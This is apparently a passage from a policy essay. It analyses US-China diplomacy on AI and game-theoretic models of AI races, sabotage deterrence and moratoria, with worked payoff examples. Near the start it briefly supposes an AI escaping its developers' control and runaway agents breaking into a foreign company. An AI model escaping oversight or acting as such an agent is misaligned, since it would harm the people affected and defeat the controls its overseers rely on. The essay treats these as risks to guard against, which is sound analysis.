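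Patell and Guest suggest measures such as public commitments, limits on who may use the most powerful systems, and respect for other countries' sovereignty written into the documents that govern how AI models behave. A foreign government would struggle to check that last measure, and a model's owner could retrain the model. None of these measures would protect anybody from an American AI that escaped American control. To assess that danger, China would want to know how carefully American laboratories were working, and talks could cover this.

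Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. At their White House summit on 24 September, they launched a formal dialogue on it but left Taiwan and their competition over technology unresolved, according to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026). The White House said the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The United States also announced a channel for AI incidents. If runaway agents broke into a Chinese company, a working channel would let American officials explain what had happened before Chinese officials decided how to respond.

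Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The Chinese account said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. These accounts also don't mention a promise to leave each other's AI projects alone, which Mazarr wants the two countries to make first.

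## What formal models say about stability

Game theory studies problems in which each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. The promise Mazarr wants from the United States and China is one, because whether it could last depends on those expectations. Modellers list the players, their options and what each player gets from every combination of choices. They then look for an equilibrium, a combination in which no player would gain by changing only its own choice.

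Four recent models apply this method to a race for advanced AI. Their results differ on whether fear of a catastrophe would make states hold back, mostly because the models use different assumptions about what a rival does while a state waits.

### Acceleration as a prisoner's dilemma

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two identical countries. Each decides, without knowing the other's choice, whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or to accelerate by doing less to reduce the risks.

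Exactly one country develops AGI first. It receives A, the benefit of leading, and the other receives B, the benefit of adopting AGI later. Countries moving at the same pace have equal chances of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both incur a penalty c, which covers dangers such as loss of control, new weapons of mass destruction and war between great powers.

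Against a rival at baseline, a country that accelerates raises its chance of being first from one half to 1 − x, but incurs the cost c. It gains on balance if

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

If its rival is already accelerating, the country incurs c whatever it does, so it does at least as well by accelerating too. Mutual acceleration is therefore an equilibrium in this model, however large c is.

Suppose A is 100, B is 20, x is 0.25 and c is 10. The table gives this country's payoff first and its rival's second.

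| | Rival stays at baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| This country stays at baseline | 60, 60 | 30, 70 |
| This country accelerates | 70, 30 | 50, 50 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, but both then get 50 instead of the 60 they would get if both held back. If c rises to 30, each country still gets 60 if both hold back, but only 30 if both accelerate. If just one accelerates, it gets only 50 and the other gets 10. Each country now does better by holding back if the other holds back, and by accelerating if the other accelerates. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game, and it has the same structure as Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma.

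The payoffs also show how much trust restraint requires. A country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is greater than

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) / c

which is two-thirds when c is 30 and only 10 percent when c is 200. A worse catastrophe therefore makes restraint easier, but never persuades a country that is certain its rival is accelerating.

That last result depends on the assumption that two reckless projects are no more dangerous than one. Suppose one reckless project lowers each country's payoff by 30 and two lower it by 55. A country whose rival accelerates then gets 5 if it also accelerates and 10 if it holds back, so mutual acceleration is no longer an equilibrium. Two reckless projects probably are more dangerous than one, though perhaps not by much if the race ends as soon as one succeeds.

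Abraham and colleagues leave out sabotage, but it would fit into their model easily. If a country at baseline can disable an accelerating rival, its own chance of being first goes up. In the example with c at 10, a one-in-three chance of successful sabotage raises x from 0.25 to

1/3 + 2/3 × 0.25 = 0.5

and accelerating no longer makes a country more likely to win. Even a chance slightly above one in six would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game.

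These figures are far below the 90 or 99 percent reliability that sabotage seemed to need in the earlier calculations. There, a state that yielded to a threat gave up superintelligence altogether, while here a state that holds back still has an even chance of being first if its rival also holds back. Modest sabotage may therefore be enough if restraint leaves both countries a chance of being first. But the example assumes that sabotage hits only countries that accelerate and never starts a war. An accelerating country could also sabotage its slower rival, which would restore some or all of its advantage.

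### Restraint over many rounds

Governments can change course during the years it takes to develop AGI. In a second version of the model, Abraham and colleagues let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Each country can then threaten to accelerate permanently if another accelerates, a strategy game theorists call a grim trigger.

The countries also earn returns from ordinary AI in the meantime. Leaving those aside, the threat keeps both at baseline if

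a × (0.5 − x) × (A − B) < c

where a is the chance that AGI arrives during a given round. With the numbers in the table, restraint holds as long as a is below one half. If a is 10 percent, a country that cheats has a 10 percent chance of finishing the race with an expected payoff of 70, and otherwise faces an accelerating rival and expects 50. That averages 52, less than the 60 it expects from restraint. If a is 60 percent, cheating averages 62.

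In practice, a round lasts as long as a country needs to notice that its rival has accelerated and to respond. Slower detection increases *a*, and so does getting closer to AGI. An agreement could therefore work for years and then collapse as AGI gets close, even if neither government had changed its view of the prize or the dangers.

The returns from ordinary AI could strengthen or weaken stability. Without any threat of punishment, a country would stay at baseline only if that earned more in each round than accelerating did. In the example, the difference would have to be about 1.1 points per round if AGI had a 10 percent chance of arriving each round, and 10 points if the chance were 50 percent. Slower development seems unlikely to earn more unless accidents or a public backlash reduced the returns from accelerating.

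The grim trigger also fails if both countries know which round will be the last. Neither can punish the other afterwards, so both accelerate in that round. Knowing this, they have nothing to lose by accelerating in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Nobody knows the date of AGI that precisely, but confident forecasts of a particular year would bring governments closer to this situation.

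### Sabotage as the normal state of affairs

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, models a game in which the United States and China each choose once, with sabotage as one of the basic choices. Their economies would grow fastest if they cooperated, but in equilibrium each adopts a policy of sabotaging the other.

Suppose, using invented scores, that two countries each get 3 if neither sabotages the other and 1 if both do. If only one commits sabotage, it gets 4 and its victim gets 0. Each country then scores higher by committing sabotage, whatever the other does.

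This is a poor equilibrium for MAIM. In Root's starting game, each country sabotages the other even if the other holds back, so holding back doesn't bring the safety that Schelling thought a threat must offer.

In principle, repeating the game should let countries make sabotage conditional. With the scores above and a grim trigger, they would leave each other alone if each thought there was at least a one-in-three chance of another round. But Root finds that repetition strengthens the incentives to compete, as do pre-emptive strikes and "wonder weapons", powerful new weapons that an AGI breakthrough might produce.

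Wonder weapons could easily undo the benefits of repetition. If sabotaging a trusting rival also brought a weapon worth 10 points, the saboteur would get 14 instead of 4, and the chance of another round would have to be at least 85 percent to keep the peace. If the weapon let its owner win outright, there would be no later round in which the victim could retaliate. Delaney suggests that the leader in AI could use a large lead to interfere with its rivals' AI development, so such a lead might have a similar effect even before it produced weapons.

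Finally, Root adds dangers that accumulate and affect everyone, such as misuse, misaligned AI and the spread of dangerous systems. These could make cooperation on nonproliferation possible. In the invented example, suppose any sabotage also takes 2 points from each country because it makes such dangers worse. Sabotaging a peaceful rival then scores 2, less than the 3 from leaving it alone, but a country under attack still does better by retaliating. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, as raising the cost of acceleration did in Abraham and colleagues' model.

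### Why a worse catastrophe might deter nobody

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a gloomier conclusion by comparing the decision to deploy AGI with a nuclear first strike. Let V be what a state would gain from a successful strike, π the chance that the strike succeeds, D the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I the cost of striking. If the state waits, peace continues and it gets zero. Striking is worthwhile only if V is above

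V* = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

This is close to the earlier rule for deterrence by punishment, except that retaliation is now certain if the strike fails. If I is 1 and D is 100, the threshold is 910 when the strike has a 10 percent chance of success and about 12 when it has a 90 percent chance. Doubling the damage from retaliation raises these thresholds to 1,810 and about 23.

In the AI race, V is the value of AGI, I is the cost of deploying it, and π is the chance that it is safe. If it isn't, both states suffer a catastrophe that costs each of them D. In the simplest case, the winner takes everything. The state that deploys first, the leader, expects

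π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

and the follower expects

−(1 − π) × D

The expected loss from catastrophe is the same whether a state leads or follows, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. Leading is better whenever V is above I / π, where π is the chance that AGI is safe. If I is 1 and π is 10 percent, that threshold is 10, whether D, the damage from a catastrophe, is 100 or a million.

Suppose V is 500 and D is 100. The leader expects to lose 41 and the follower 90, so each state would rather deploy first, although both would be better off if neither did. Tan calls the range of V where this happens the "suicide region", which here runs from 10 to 910. If D doubles, the upper limit rises to 1,810, so a worse catastrophe widens the range in which states deploy AGI that they expect to harm them.

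The result comes from what the two models assume about waiting. A state that refrains from a nuclear strike gets continued peace, but a state that refrains from deploying AGI gets a rival that certainly deploys it, with the same risk. Tan defends this by modelling a race already under way, in which the rival's acceleration is the default. But governments are rarely certain what a rival will do. If r is the chance that the rival deploys AGI while the state waits, the threshold becomes

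V* = (I + (1 − r) × (1 − π) × D) / π

With I at 1, D at 100 and a 10 percent chance that AGI is safe, the threshold is 10 if the rival is certain to deploy, 100 if it is 90 percent likely to deploy, and 460 if it is 50 percent likely to. If the rival would never deploy first, the threshold is 910, the same as for a nuclear strike. The size of the catastrophe therefore matters whenever a state thinks its rival might hold back.

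The prospect of a larger catastrophe can even make a state hurry if it believes its own AGI would be safer than its rival's. Suppose the state puts its own chance of building safe AGI at 11 percent and its rival's at 10 percent, and is sure the rival will deploy. With the same costs as before, the threshold falls to zero, so the state would deploy AGI even if it expected no other benefit. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

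### Could sabotage make states cautious again?

Credible sabotage could make the decision to deploy depend again on the size of the catastrophe. A state that can stop its rival's project has less reason to rush its own. If its sabotage would work half the time against a rival that was otherwise certain to deploy, r falls from 1 to 0.5 and the threshold rises from 10 to 460. Doubling the catastrophe would then raise the threshold to 910. Sabotage has this effect only if the state trusts its ability to find and disable the rival's project in time.

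A threat can also penalize only the leader for deploying. Tan studies such a penalty in the form of private liability. Before deploying AGI, a developer would post collateral, which it would forfeit if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. The follower doesn't pay, so the penalty doesn't cancel out. To make the leader wait until deployment benefited the two countries taken together, the collateral would have to be 2D, twice one country's loss from a catastrophe. Tan acknowledges that nobody could post that much against global ruin, but a smaller amount would still raise the threshold.

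A rival's threat of punishment could play the same role. If a state would suffer harm H with probability q for deploying AGI first, the threshold is

V* = (I + q × H) / π

If safe AGI is worth 500 and the chance of achieving it is 10 percent, waiting is better only when the expected punishment exceeds 49. The value of AGI above which racing beats waiting now depends on the punishment and not directly on D, the size of the catastrophe. D could still matter indirectly, because a rival that fears a worse catastrophe should be more willing to attack, which raises q, the probability of an attack. Mazarr considers MAIM's basic threat not credible. If he is right, q is close to zero and the threshold falls back to about 10.

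States could also make losing less frightening. Tan considers a treaty that gives the follower a share S of the gains. The threshold for deploying first becomes

V* = I / ((1 − 2S) × π)

A 25 percent share raises it only from 10 to 20. Closing the suicide region would require giving the follower almost 50 percent, because when the prize is enormous, even a slightly larger share for the leader can justify a race. The follower would also have to believe that a state with decisive power would still hand over the promised share.

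Inspections have mixed effects in Tan's account. If they show that a rival is years from AGI, the leader can spend time on safety. But if they show that the leader is about to finish, the follower may rush out an unsafe system of its own. MAIM's supporters would want the follower to respond with sabotage instead, so their approach also depends on the follower having more confidence in sabotage than in its own unfinished AGI.

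### When a pause serves self-interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask how bad losing control of superintelligence would have to be before a selfish state preferred a moratorium. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause. The chance of catastrophe is 15 percent if a racing state wins, a figure loosely based on surveys of AI researchers, and zero if a pausing state wins. But pausing makes a state less likely to win.

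In the model, a safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Each state loses C in a catastrophe. The chance of winning depends on the gap between the states' capabilities, but a larger value of the parameter σ makes that gap matter less and luck matter more.

Suppose the two states are equally capable. The formulas of Roussel and colleagues then give these minimum values of C:

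| Conditions | To pause if the rival pauses | To pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little luck (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more luck (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30 percent, little luck (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |

When the winner takes all and luck matters little, both states race if they think a catastrophe would be less than 1.6 times as bad as victory would be good. If they think it would be more than 8.9 times as bad, each pauses whatever the other does. Between those values, each wants to pause only if it trusts the other to pause too.

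The gap between 1.6 and 8.9 is so large because pausing alone does little to reduce the risk of catastrophe. If a state pauses while its rival races, its chance of winning falls from 50 to 18 percent, but the risk of catastrophe falls only from 15 to about 12 percent. C therefore almost cancels out, as D does in Tan's model.

Unequal states can make different choices. Suppose the winner takes all, σ is 0.1, and the frontrunner would win 88 percent of the time if both states made the same choice. For C between about 1.4 and 3.6, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races, because racing against a paused frontrunner raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion". A leading state might therefore have more reason to threaten sabotage against a reckless follower than the usual account of MAIM suggests.

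In this model, one state still wins when both pause, so the "moratorium" resembles a slow and perfectly safe race more than a ban. Under a real ban, nobody would win while it lasted. If each state considered that as bad as a safe defeat in a winner-takes-all race, C would have to be at least 5.7, instead of 1.6, for equally capable states to keep the ban. Most governments would presumably much prefer a stalemate to defeat, so the true threshold should be lower than 5.7.

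Many people would say that human extinction is far more than nine times as bad as winning a race is good. If governments agreed, and accepted that the risk is 15 percent, the model implies that they should pause without waiting for each other. Roussel and colleagues think governments don't yet see the danger this way but are moving in that direction. They cite a poll in which 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. They also cite the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI risks, which 28 countries signed, and new government institutes for AI safety.

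This evidence shows more concern about AI, but it is little help in judging how leaders compare a catastrophe with defeat by a rival. Much of it is American, and in January 2025 Donald Trump revoked one of the cited measures, Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Governments may also value victory more than they used to. C measures how bad a catastrophe would be relative to the value of victory, so it can stay the same or fall even as people become more afraid.

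### Companies, third countries and human players

In all four models, racing becomes more attractive as the winner's advantage over the loser grows. The models by Abraham and colleagues, Tan, and Roussel and colleagues also imply that a state which is sure its rival will race has little reason to hold back, unless it expects a catastrophe to be many times worse than losing. These results give some support to the reassurance plans that Mazarr and others propose, but less to threats, because none of the three models includes an attack that might fail, hit the wrong project or start a war.

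The formal models don't include private companies as players, although these companies build today's strongest AI systems. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments guide their companies' choices. If a government promised restraint but couldn't enforce it at home, the result would look much like cheating to its rival.

More players also make trust harder to sustain. In the earlier example with c at 30, a country needed to be at least two-thirds sure that its rival would hold back. Suppose it faces four rivals with the same payoffs, and each has an independent 90 percent chance of holding back. The chance that all four hold back is about 66 percent, just below that threshold. Tan argues that his result survives with more players, since the catastrophe still cancels out between any two of them. That is true if somebody is sure to deploy AGI, and extra players make it more likely that somebody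 will.

Governments may also disagree about the danger, though Abraham and colleagues assume that they agree. Suppose one government puts the cost of acceleration at 10 and the other puts it at 30, with the other numbers as before. The less worried government accelerates whatever the other does. If the more worried one knows this, it accelerates too. Persuading only Washington or only Beijing of the dangers might therefore not stop either from accelerating.

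Roussel and colleagues expect a moratorium to be easier to sustain when states are unsure of their relative positions, which is consistent with an older model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. But Abraham and colleagues point out that states need to detect cheating before they can punish it. A good inspection system might therefore confirm that both sides were keeping to an agreed limit while revealing as little as possible about how close each was to AGI.

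It may also be unrealistic to model AGI as a single event that one country reaches first. In its report on the superpowers and AGI, CNAS divides the race into four phases, according to whether one, both or neither of the two countries has AGI or is close to it. It warns that the phases might blur together if AGI arrives gradually or nobody can observe its arrival. There might then be no clear first mover, and the winner's advantage that drives all these models could be much smaller.

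Exercises with human players can include some of what the equations leave out. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games of Intelligence Rising, an exercise about possible AI futures, run over four years. It found that races were destabilising and that international cooperation was crucial to reducing catastrophic risks. Aligning companies' interests with national ones also proved hard, a problem that cannot arise in a model whose only players are states. But the organisers write the rules that determine what racing leads to, so these findings are weak evidence about how a real race would go.

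The games are more informative about how people reason under pressure. *Infinite Potential*, a RAND report (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), describes exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to the development of an AGI. Those who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, as the models would predict. Carrying out that response would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. The participants' advice also depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on what each of them meant by AGI.
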